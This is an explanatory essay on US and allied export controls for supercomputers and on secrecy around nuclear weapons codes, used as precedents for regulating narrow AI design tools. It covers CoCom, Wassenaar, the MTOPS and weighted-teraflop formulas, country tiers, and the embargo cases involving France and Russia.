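# Supercomputer export controls and nuclear weapons codes as precedents for controlling narrow AI design tools

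## Background: export licences, supercomputers, weapons codes and design tools

For most of the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted the sale of powerful computers to countries they regarded as military threats, and they have kept looser restrictions since. They did so partly to slow those countries' work on weapons, especially nuclear weapons. Over the same decades, they kept secret their weapons codes, which are computer programs that simulate how a weapon of a given design would behave.

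Supercomputer export controls and restrictions on nuclear weapons codes were both meant to stop particular users from getting the means to design something dangerous, so they are precedents for controlling design tools. A design tool is a narrow program, AI or not, that has no goals of its own and searches for designs that score well against a target its user supplies. Engineers already use such tools for antennas, aircraft parts and drug molecules, and some tools could in principle produce designs that nobody should build. A government that wanted to prevent this could restrict fast computers, the program itself, its users and uses, or the materials and machinery needed to build the design. Cold War governments tried all four in some form.

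### Licences and dual-use goods

An export licence is a government's permission for one particular export, which can be know-how as well as a physical product. About 95 percent of the items exported from the United States don't need one, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. Exporters have to work out for themselves whether their product needs a licence.

The hard cases are mostly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The official US wording, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, lists terrorism alongside military uses. The EAR are the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on such goods. A fast computer is the standard example of a dual-use item, because the same hardware can forecast the weather, model a car crash or simulate a weapon.

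The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Some prohibitions apply only to items on a published control list. Others apply to all items subject to the regulations, so a product that can be exported to most customers without a licence may still need one because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do. Export law has therefore long included controls on users, and applying such controls to AI would not require a new kind of legal device.

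### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Refusing an export licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same goods from another country. The Western allies dealt with this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). They agreed on its framework in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members, later growing to seventeen.

*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published in 1979, describes CoCom as an informal committee with no treaty behind it and probably no written agreement of any kind. Its members had a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow rules they had all agreed on, but the committee could not enforce them. In the early years, American aid gave members much of their incentive to comply. US aid to Western Europe in 1949 came to almost $6.3 billion, while the region's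 whole trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion.

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, for atomic energy (fissionable materials, reactors and their components) and for industrial goods with military potential, including computers. A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item to the East could have its government request an exception, and delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests. Approval had to be unanimous, so any single member had a veto, as a CIA paper pointed out. The United States had a reputation as the strictest member, but it also made the most requests, accounting for 500 of the 1,035 exceptions that CoCom approved in 1978. This was probably because US firms led the world in computers and so had the most sales to ask about. The controls also had a gap, because according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States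 controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

In November 1993, CoCom's members agreed that a committee organised around East and West no longer made sense. CoCom ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, little more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where governments negotiated it. By its own account, the Arrangement had 33 founding members in July 1996, including Russia, and its control lists took effect on 1 November that year.

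Wassenaar is much weaker. Members keep a common list and tell one another about sales, but each government decides for itself what to allow. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, points out that no member can overturn another's decision, and that nothing forbids an "undercut", in which one country sells what another has just refused to sell. The arrangement also names no target countries. It now has 42 members, including Russia, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports has obstructed updates to the lists. The United States has built its recent controls on China outside Wassenaar, alone or with a few allies.

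Most of the main dates below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson and from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that the US government commissioned. From the early 1990s to 2006, US rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A control threshold is the rating above which an export needs a licence.

- 1949: Congress passes the Export Control Act, and the allies agree on CoCom.
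- Mid-1970s: Cray Research brings its first supercomputers to market.
- 1984: The United States and Japan agree to control supercomputer sales jointly.
- January 1985: The US Commerce Department frees the first wave of personal computers for export.
- 1991: The United States and Japan set the line for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS.
- February 1994: The line moves to 1,500 MTOPS.
- March 1994: CoCom ends.
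- 1996: The United States sorts countries into four tiers with different thresholds, and the Wassenaar lists take effect.
- November 1997: Congress tightens the rules on computer sales to a group of countries that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan.
- March 2002: The threshold for that group goes up to 190,000 MTOPS.
- December 2005: Wassenaar members approve a new measure of computing power to succeed MTOPS.
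- 2018: The Export Control Reform Act gives US controls a legal basis with no expiry date.
- From 2022: The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

### What a designer needs besides a computer

For export purposes, a high-performance computer is one fast enough by the standard of its day to need special permission. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, observed that the desktops of the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s, so the kinds of machine the term covers keep changing.

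A supercomputer cannot design anything by itself. To simulate a nuclear weapon, its owner also needs a weapons code, an input file describing the particular design, and test data, which are measurements from real experiments. Scientists use test data to correct the simulation and to check it, by simulating an old test and comparing the computed result with the measured one. The further a new design departs from anything tested, the less useful this check is. After the simulation, building the weapon still requires obtaining the materials, making the parts and assembling them.

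People who confuse computers with weapons codes and design tools can easily misjudge what a computer sale gives away. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a fast computer is not strictly necessary for designing nuclear weapons, since designers produced the first atomic weapons with slide rules. Nor is it sufficient for simulating a nuclear test, because a simulation also depends on codes and data that come partly from actual explosions. Few countries have carried out such tests, and those that have guard the results closely. But a country that has the data can use a fast computer to replace some or all further tests and to hide the progress of its programme. The same computer is therefore worth far more to some buyers than to others, even though its speed rating is the same.

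### Simulators and optimizers

A weapons code is a simulator that predicts how a given weapon design would behave. The user has to come up with the design and describe it in an input file. If the result is unsatisfactory, the user has to work out what to change, edit the file and run the code again.

An optimizer automates that loop. It generates a candidate design, runs it through a simulator, and uses the result to score how close the candidate comes to the design target, meaning the property or specification the user wants. It keeps the candidates with the best scores, generates new ones (often by altering the best of the old), and repeats until the scores stop improving or time runs out. Design tools are optimizers in this sense. A trained AI model can propose the candidates or replace a slow simulator with a fast approximation.

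For a harmless example, suppose a radio engineer wants a small wire antenna that radiates evenly across the sky. Her tool goes through 10,000 shapes, and simulating each one takes a billion operations. Leaving aside the trivial cost of scoring, the total is

10,000 × 10^9 = 10^13 operations.

A computer running at 195 MTOPS, the supercomputer line of 1991, would need about 14 hours for this. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which brings the job down to somewhere between 14 and 28 minutes. (Real programs rarely reach the theoretical rating, so both figures are optimistic.)

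Now the engineer wants a narrow beam pointing one way. She rewrites the few lines that compute the score and leaves the simulator unchanged. The tool again tests 10,000 shapes at a billion operations each, for the same total of 10^13, but it produces a different antenna. An inspector who could see only the operation count could not tell the two runs apart. A harder target may require testing more candidates to find a good design, but a target can be hard without being harmful.

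*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes how NASA engineers designed an antenna for the three Space Technology 5 satellites using two evolutionary algorithms, which generate new candidates from the best earlier ones. The engineers had built the two best designs and were putting them through flight qualification when the mission requirements changed. They made minimal changes to the algorithms, mostly in the scoring formulas, and within a month they had designed two new antennas, built prototypes and tested them. One of the new designs went into space in March 2006. This was impressively fast, but the team already had working software and the means to build and test hardware.

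The design loop works the same way whatever the antenna is for. A design tool therefore becomes hazardous, if at all, through a user who either picks a harmful target and has the means to make the resulting design, or sets a target carelessly and builds the result without checking it. This distinguishes design tools from the AI systems that people worry might pursue aims nobody gave them. The hazard is also limited because a tool can score only what its simulator models, so a tool that models radio waves can score any kind of antenna but nothing else.

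### Four places for a control

A government can control the computer, the program, what the user brings to the program, or the physical work that follows, and people who favour controls disagree about which to choose.

The case for restricting computing performance has the longest history. Goodman and colleagues set out three conditions for it to work. Some important military problems must be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without a fast machine. Hostile countries must have the scientists and armed forces to use one. And the machines must have features that let governments control them. Goodman and colleagues judged that all three conditions held during the Cold War and still held in 1995, though less strongly.

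A government could instead control the program, either by keeping it secret, as with weapons codes, or by requiring a licence to export it. Governments also keep test data secret along with the codes. These controls are vulnerable to publication. The export regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security administers mostly don't cover software that is already publicly available, with exceptions such as some encryption software.

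The user's purpose enters through the input file or the design target. Controlling these means deciding who may run the tool and what they may use it for. This is difficult because an operation count does not reveal the target, as the antenna example showed, so somebody has to inspect the request itself or trust the user's description of it.

The last option is to leave design uncontrolled and control the steps that come after it. CoCom did this from the beginning, through its atomic energy list and the metalworking machinery on its industrial list. The most notorious breach of its rules involved such machinery. In 1987 US analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new, much quieter propellers, and investigators traced them to advanced milling machinery from Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. Both governments had allowed the exports. Galeev and Sastry recount that Norway's trade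 ministry had listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian facility, while Japan's had registered the machines as older models that were not on CoCom's lists.

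## How the computer thresholds were calculated, set and raised

Controlling computing performance, unlike the other three options, requires a numerical threshold. Officials needed a scale for rating any machine and a reason to set the threshold at a particular point on it. They also had to keep raising the threshold because computers kept getting faster.

For seven years after their 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name rather than defining by a performance scale. The US Commerce Department treated a new machine as a supercomputer if it exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. (Floating-point arithmetic handles very large and very small numbers, and most scientific programs depend on it.) The department did not publish this criterion, and Goodman and colleagues report that manufacturers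 came to see its licensing decisions as arbitrary. In December 1988 it proposed a public definition at 160 million operations per second, the theoretical peak of the 1970s Cray-1. CoCom adopted the MTOPS rating in June 1990, and a year later the United States and Japan replaced their list of names with a threshold of 195 MTOPS.

### The MTOPS formula

A computer's MTOPS rating was officially called its composite theoretical performance. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) gives the calculation in three steps.

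The exporter first calculates the rate, R, of each "computing element", typically the arithmetic unit of a processor, in millions of operations per second. For floating-point arithmetic, R is the rate of addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For a unit that handles only whole numbers, R is a third of its addition rate.

The next step adjusts R for word length, the number of bits in the numbers that the unit works on:

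theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + word length / 96)

The bracketed term equals 1 at 64 bits and 2/3 at 32 bits. A unit that performs 300 million operations per second therefore rates 300 MTOPS with 64-bit numbers and 200 MTOPS with 32-bit numbers. If a unit can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the highest result.

Finally, the exporter adds up the elements, starting with the fastest, and discounts every one after the first:

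rating = TP1 + C2 × TP2 + C3 × TP3 + … + Cn × TPn

TP stands for the theoretical performance of each element and C for the discount. For processors that share a memory, C is 0.75. Suppose each processor rates 1,000 MTOPS:

- One processor: 1,000
- Two processors: 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 1,750
- Three processors: 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 2,500

The 1996 rules required a licence to export a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in China or Russia. The two-processor machine was below that threshold, but adding one board for a third processor put it above the threshold, so it needed a licence.

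A buyer could add that board after delivery. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, discussed this in *Export Controls* (2000). A computer with four processor slots but only one processor would probably leave the country without a licence, and the customer could then buy three more uncontrolled processors. The regulations did cover boards specially designed to combine processors into a machine above the limit, but not ordinary microprocessors. One proposal was to rate every machine as though all its slots were full. Critics replied that customers could still link whole computers together, or wait for the next generation of chips and install those.

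The discount is steeper for large machines whose processors each have their own memory. C is at most 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Take a machine with 512 processors, each rated at 200 MTOPS, with fast links between them. Its rating is

200 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 256 × 0.30) = 41,330 MTOPS.

Simple addition would have given 102,400. The formula gave a lower figure because a thousand processors rarely do a thousand times the work of one, but it made the same reduction whatever program the computer was running. Computers connected only by an ordinary local network did not count as one machine, however many there were.

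### What the rating leaves out

MTOPS measured how fast a machine could do arithmetic if nothing delayed it. In practice, a processor often waits for data from memory or from other processors. GAO said the measure left out factors including memory access times, internal bus speeds (how fast data moves inside the machine) and methods of interconnection.

This criticism is a little too harsh on interconnection, because the formula included a term for it. When processors had separate memories, the exporter multiplied C by the ratio of the link speed to 20 megabytes per second, capped at 1. A link of 10 megabytes per second therefore halved the credit for a processor, although fast processors among the first dozen were exempt from this reduction. Links of 20 and 1,000 megabytes per second received the same credit. The same regulations separately controlled external linking equipment only above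 1.25 gigabytes per second, more than 60 times the speed at which the rating stopped rising.

In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, manufacturers and academics to decide whether the measure was still good enough. They thought it still worked for a single processor, but found that the performance of complete systems could differ from the rating by up to a factor of two. A computer rated at 1,500 MTOPS could therefore outperform one rated at 2,500, yet only the slower machine would need a licence under a 2,000 MTOPS threshold. By 2000, according to GAO, government and industry experts agreed that the measure was no longer valid.

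The measure was crude because, according to Goodman and colleagues, its designers wanted something simple that would work for many kinds of hardware and would not depend on the software. A test using real programs would have been more accurate, but officials would then have had to decide which programs mattered, and a machine could do well on one and badly on another.

### A floor and a ceiling

In 1995 Goodman and colleagues proposed a method for deciding which rating should be the threshold. They based it on their three conditions for such controls: there must be important problems that need fast machines, hostile countries must be able to use those machines, and governments must be able to control them. The controls have no purpose if either of the first two conditions fails, and no effect if the third fails. Goodman and colleagues also noted that these conditions assume that computing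 speed matters most for the problems in question, that a single number can capture it, and that the hostile countries have no other supply of fast machines.

The method turns the conditions into a range of possible thresholds. Its floor is the lower bound of controllability, the performance below which machines are too common and too easily moved for export rules to control. The estimate of this bound was based on how many machines of each kind manufacturers sold, how large the machines were, how many firms and dealers handled them, and how easily a buyer could expand them. It allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. If a country of concern already had a faster machine, whether made there or obtained elsewhere, the floor rose to that machine's performance.

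They put the floor for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The ceiling is the lowest minimum requirement that lies above the floor, since a higher threshold would release the hardware for a task that controls could still obstruct. A minimum requirement is the least computing performance with which someone can do a task acceptably, and a deadline often determines it. A codebreaker who needs an answer within 24 hours has little use for a machine that takes a month. The researchers asked people who worked on military applications for the smallest machine they could manage with, then looked up its MTOPS rating. They found one group of research and development tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another of military operations starting at about 10,000.

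A defensible threshold for mid-1995 therefore lay between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and the choice within that range depended on a government's priorities. A cautious government would stay near the bottom to control everything it could. One that cared more about sales could go almost to the top without giving up control of any known application, and might go higher if few applications would be lost and the market was large.

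The lower bound on the threshold rises as faster computers become common, while the minimum computing power needed for a fixed task stays the same or slowly falls as programmers find more efficient methods. Once the lower bound exceeds that minimum, as it eventually does, export controls cannot keep the necessary hardware from a determined buyer.

The researchers forecast that the floor would pass the 7,000 group by about 1997. There would still be a case for controls, because the 10,000 group would become the new ceiling. A floor of 16,000 would exceed both groups, and unless a new and more demanding task had appeared by then, there would be no ceiling and nothing for a threshold to protect. The range can also close from above, if the fastest machines on the market are hardly faster than the fastest uncontrollable ones. The researchers thought this could happen if manufacturers moved from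 specialised supercomputers to assemblies of common parts.

Their evidence was thinner than their method suggests. The study took about three months, and they called controllability a partly subjective quality. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that they had not shown that high-performance computers were uncontrollable, either because the machines were available worldwide or because governments lacked the resources to control them. GAO also faulted them for not assessing how countries of concern could use the machines. At least one of their forecasts was correct, though. They expected computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS to be widely available by 1997, and the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in April 2002) later confirmed that they were.

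Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but much weaker than before. Many military applications needed computers, but it was hard to find any that were extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that would suffer badly without a computer fast enough to control. Most applications failed at least one of these tests, which is a more serious weakness than a threshold set too low, because changing the threshold would not fix it.

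### Country tiers and rising thresholds

Bargaining shaped the early thresholds more than analysis did. By 1993, makers of ordinary workstations were finding that their products counted as supercomputers, and a Silicon Graphics employee challenged Bill Clinton about this in front of the national press during his first visit to Silicon Valley after his election. That September, an interdepartmental committee proposed raising the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan would agree only to 1,500, and that figure entered the US rules through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994).

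In January 1996 the United States replaced its single threshold for nearly all countries with a system of four country tiers. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a country's tier depended on whether it complied with nonproliferation agreements, on its relations with the United States, and on the risk that goods sent there would be diverted elsewhere.

- Tier 1 covered mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Mexico. Exports there needed no licence.
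- Tier 2 took in much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Central and Eastern Europe, with a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 had 50 members, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military buyers there faced a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS and civilian buyers one of 7,000.
- Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, to which the United States allowed practically no such exports.

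Under these rules, a firm could ship a 5,000 MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a licence, but needed one to ship the same computer to a Chinese military laboratory. A country could also change tiers. Bulgaria moved straight from tier 3 to tier 1 in 2006, after it had joined NATO and the main export control groups and tightened its own controls.

The 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS thresholds match the two groups of applications that Goodman and colleagues had identified, and their study provided much of the basis for the new policy. The 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers does not fit their method, because it was at most half the floor they had estimated for mid-1995. By their reasoning, a military buyer could have got a machine of that speed anyway, through a civilian front or a dealer who did not check buyers.

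The main changes in the MTOPS thresholds were as follows.

| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | Tier 2 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Tier 3, military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian buyers |
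| July 1999 | 6,500 | Tier 3, military buyers |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | Tier 2 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3, all buyers |

The dates from 1999 on are announcement dates, and some changes took effect later. For example, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added the August 2000 figures to the regulations that October. In January 2001 Clinton also merged tiers 1 and 2, which ended the separate threshold for tier 2.

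From 195 to 190,000 is a factor of about 974, or just under ten doublings. June 1991 to January 2002 is 127 months, so the threshold doubled about every 13 months:

127 / log2(974) = 127 / 9.93 ≈ 12.8 months.

This is only a rough comparison, since the 195 applied to most of the world and the 190,000 to tier 3. The threshold also rose less steadily than the average suggests. For civilian buyers in tier 3, it stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, although Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every twelve months and expected the floor to pass 7,000 by about 1997. For some of that time, the government was probably requiring licences for machines it could not effectively control. The threshold then rose 27-fold in two and a half years, doubling about every six months.

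Congress contributed to the delay in raising the thresholds. A law it passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials at Commerce, Defense, State or Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 figure, but had to send Congress a justification and wait six months. If the appropriate figure doubled every 13 months, it would have grown by almost 40 percent during that wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

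The law also kept MTOPS in use after officials had lost faith in it. In January 2001 Clinton said he favoured ending export controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard for them existed, but he kept the controls because the law required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

For each increase, the president's justification to Congress had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, what military uses the computers might have, and how those uses would affect US security. These requirements resemble the 1995 method, with foreign availability in place of the floor and military uses in place of the ceiling. The January 2002 increase shows how loosely the government applied them. A single Itanium, Intel's new server chip, was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, then the level at which a computer went onto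 the control list. In tier 3, a computer between 6,500 and 85,000 MTOPS qualified for an exception that spared the exporter a licence application. The administration expected servers with 32 Itanium chips to be common by early 2002, and it set the new threshold at 190,000 MTOPS to let them through. The official formula gives only 157,625 MTOPS for 32 chips of 6,500 MTOPS sharing a memory, so the forecast presumably assumed faster chips.

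GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked the forecast and found that, of the ten companies the president's report had named as producers of such servers, only Unisys was making one in May 2002. A market research firm told GAO that nobody had shipped any in the first quarter. Several companies had no plans to build one because they saw no software or demand for it. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign availability because industry had already made its case informally. GAO also found the sections of the president's report on military uses and national security inadequate. The State Department conceded some of the shortcomings but still supported the increase, arguing that countries could link smaller computers together anyway.

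According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), the general control level rose from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2003, and computers below the new level needed no licence except for embargoed and sanctioned destinations.

### Weighted teraflops

By then the United States was looking for a better measure, because officials thought MTOPS gave similar ratings to machines of very different military value. Some supercomputers used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. These machines were expensive, specialised and made by few firms. Other large computers combined many cheap microprocessors of the kind found in ordinary desktops. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) argued that the old formula probably understated the performance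 of vector machines relative to these computers. The old formula also counted the short-word arithmetic that microprocessors use for sound and video, which could overstate their scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

The new rating, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and one teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the most such operations it can complete in one clock cycle (F) by the number of cycles per second (S) and by a weight (W), and then adds up the results:

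rating = W1 × F1 × S1 + W2 × F2 × S2 + … + Wn × Fn × Sn

W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The formula no longer discounts additional processors or adjusts for word length.

For example, an ordinary processor that completes 4 operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second has a peak of 0.008 teraflops and a rating of 0.0024 WT. Under the 2006 threshold of 0.75 WT, a computer could contain up to 312 of these processors without needing a licence. A vector processor with the same peak would rate 0.0072 WT, so the limit would be 104. The threshold was therefore equivalent to a peak of 2.5 teraflops for ordinary machines and about 0.83 teraflops for vector machines.

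The new formula still has no term for memory, and it drops MTOPS's limited allowance for link speed. Since 1999 experts had suggested including memory and interconnection bandwidth, or just counting processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected these alternatives because it found that each one either raised problems of definition or required more of the manufacturers' confidential data. The weights partly compensate for the omissions by counting vector processors more heavily, since vector machines came closer to their theoretical peak on many important programs. The single weight of 0.3 for all ordinary processors is, as the Bureau said, a "rough approximation". *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, which the Bureau issued that December, still took 32 pages to explain the formula.

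The reasons for choosing 0.75 WT again resemble a floor and a ceiling. The Bureau wanted to stop controlling the kind of computing power that China already had in clusters of ordinary computers, some of which ranked among the world's 500 fastest machines. It also wanted to keep controlling the high-end machines that the Defense and Energy Departments used for research and simulation. As in 2002, GAO was not satisfied. Its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government had not fully met the three requirements of the 1997 law.

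Officials converted some of the lesser thresholds without reconsidering them. The United States had a threshold of 6 MTOPS for its own anti-terrorism controls, which were not part of the Wassenaar agreement. That was about the speed of the Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. To convert the threshold, the Bureau applied the new formula to the 386 and rounded the result up to 0.00001 WT.

The main threshold kept rising, but more slowly than before. In February 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) issued a rule revising the control-list entry for computers. BakerHostetler's *US Department of Commerce Updates the Commerce Control List*, a law firm's summary, reports that the limit rose from 29 to 70 WT. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list has the same limit. The threshold rose from 0.75 to 70 WT in about 17 years, doubling about every 31 months, compared with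 every 13 months in the MTOPS years.

The threshold still appears to be 70 WT in 2026. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still require applicants to state a computer's adjusted peak performance, and chip makers still publish these ratings. In an April list, AMD (2026) rates its fastest server processor at 5.391 WT, about seven times the 2006 licensing threshold for a whole computer. Twelve of these processors in one computer would stay under 70 WT, but thirteen would exceed it.

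## The case that limits on computing performance work

People who defend limits on computing performance think a limit can be worth having even if it does not stop a country for good. A country that cannot buy a fast computer can run its simulations on a slower one, simplify them, or try to build a fast machine itself. Each of these options takes time or money, or leaves the designers less sure of their results.

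How much time a limit buys depends on how much of the project is computing. If computing takes up a fraction f of the work, and the limit makes it s times slower, the whole project takes

1 − f + f × s

times as long. Take a five-year project in which computing accounts for a tenth of the time, and a limit that makes the computing ten times slower. The project now takes 1.9 times as long, or nine and a half years. If computing accounts for only a hundredth of the time, the factor is 1.09 and the delay is about five months. Designers would probably cut back on simulation before they waited that long, so some of the cost would turn up as uncertainty instead.

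The other half of the argument is that governments can track hardware more easily than software or knowledge. Anyone can copy a program, and scientists who change employers take their knowledge with them. An early supercomputer was a large machine from one of a handful of firms, and its buyer needed the firm's engineers for years afterwards. Johnston thinks the controls worked until the mid-to-late 1980s because a buyer could hardly get such a machine secretly or keep it running alone. Goodman and colleagues also thought governments could control such machines during the Cold War.

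The gap in computing performance between East and West was large. In May 1991 CoCom put the best performance available outside its member countries at 26 MTOPS. The supercomputer threshold that the United States and Japan adopted that year, 195 MTOPS, was 7.5 times as high. Johnston also cites a joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, which found in 1991 that Russian manufacturers could not yet match the Intel 386, then the chip in ordinary American desktops. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap was due to export controls and how much to the Soviet economy.

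Both supporters and opponents of controls cite India. Cray applied in 1990 to sell a supercomputer there, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after India had developed its own machine, which it then marketed in competition with Cray. A US Chamber of Commerce official called this "a horror story". Supporters of controls replied that the delay had postponed India's covert work on nuclear weapons, and that India would not have needed to build a computer if it could have bought an equivalent one elsewhere. The second point is a good one, but the first needs evidence about the weapons programme itself, not just about when India got a computer.

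### The embargo on France's weapons laboratory

Such evidence does exist for France, an American ally. France exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960 and then sought thermonuclear weapons, which can be far more powerful. The United States did not want it to have an independent nuclear force. In August 1963, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), Kennedy made all American help conditional on France's integration into NATO and on its nuclear policy conforming to US atomic energy law. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) restated the existing policy of opposing new national nuclear forces unless they were assigned to a NATO force.

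In the same year, Control Data and IBM announced new large computers that interested the French atomic energy commission, the CEA. American officials understood that refusing to sell them would at best slow France down. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the decision on two pending computer sales depended largely on whether "the inhibiting effect on the French program" would justify interfering with trade. He also wondered whether the sales would mark the United States as a major supplier of the French weapons programme. Rusk was undecided about the computers, but in the same letter he urged quick approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because the two countries had an agreement and a refusal would cause France only minor technical inconvenience.

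Washington refused an export licence in May 1965. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that lifted the embargo for the CEA's civilian side and kept it for the weapons division. The civilian side got a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The weapons division, still under embargo, successfully tested a thermonuclear device on 24 August 1968.

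France took eight and a half years to get from its first fission explosion to its first thermonuclear test. Britain took four years and seven months, and China, which was under a complete American trade embargo, took less than three years. Pierre Billaud, who directed the design laboratory at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames the French delay on a defence ministry that refused to fund thermonuclear research, not on a lack of computers. He recalls that his laboratory already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch. In 1965 a colleague wanted all the available computing power for a new code, but Billaud disagreed because he thought the physicists needed an idea rather than a better program. Billaud was in charge for much of the delay and had reasons to blame the ministry, but he would probably have mentioned an American embargo if it had offered an excuse.

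In the formula above, f seems to have been small, though it would have been larger later. CEA's *Les 20 ans du programme Simulation* (2016) describes how France replaced nuclear tests with simulation after its last test series in 1995 and 1996. It calls available computing power the main limit on how complex, and therefore how accurate, a weapon simulation can be. The CEA multiplied the programme's computing power by 20,000 between 1996 and 2010. An embargo in those years might have hurt France much more than the 1960s embargo did, except that by then the CEA was developing its supercomputers with Bull, a French manufacturer, partly for national independence.

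The ban had a lasting effect on what the weapons division could buy. In 1974 the US government advised IBM not to pursue a sale to it. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt write in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* that Henry Kissinger had meanwhile indicated to the French that he would look favourably on a request for a Control Data 7600. The French ordered one, IBM protested, and officials at three agencies balked at granting the licence because their only guidance was the 1964 memorandum and the Fowler-Debré letters. Fowler had also argued that the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests could forbid such a sale, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for that reading.

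In May 1976, Kissinger recommended in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that the sale go ahead as an exception. He argued that a refusal would offend the French and might force them to improvise by combining several less powerful American computers they already owned. It would not stop them from developing their nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". The 7600 had been on the market since 1969, so the embargo had helped to keep the weapons division waiting years for a machine that other customers could buy. Evidence from the people who ran the policy and from a man who worked under it indicates that its effect on the weapons was modest.

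### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

By the late 1990s the question was whether the United States had given up useful controls too soon. The January 1996 rules left exporters to judge whether a customer in Russia or China was military. That autumn the Russian atomic energy ministry tried to buy American computers openly, and the US government turned down applications from Hewlett-Packard and IBM to supply it. In February 1997 the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from Silicon Graphics anyway, without an export licence.

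According to Johnston, press reports gave the machines' performance as about 4,500 MTOPS, so Silicon Graphics needed a licence only if the customer was military. The company's head, Edward McCracken, said the Russians had described the work as environmental science, and nobody at the firm had realised that the buyer, an institute of technical physics, was the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory. The Commerce Department had listed the institute as a weapons design facility in a 1995 handbook for exporters, and the institute's own website mentioned the design of nuclear explosives.

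Exporters also illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 violations of US export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation.

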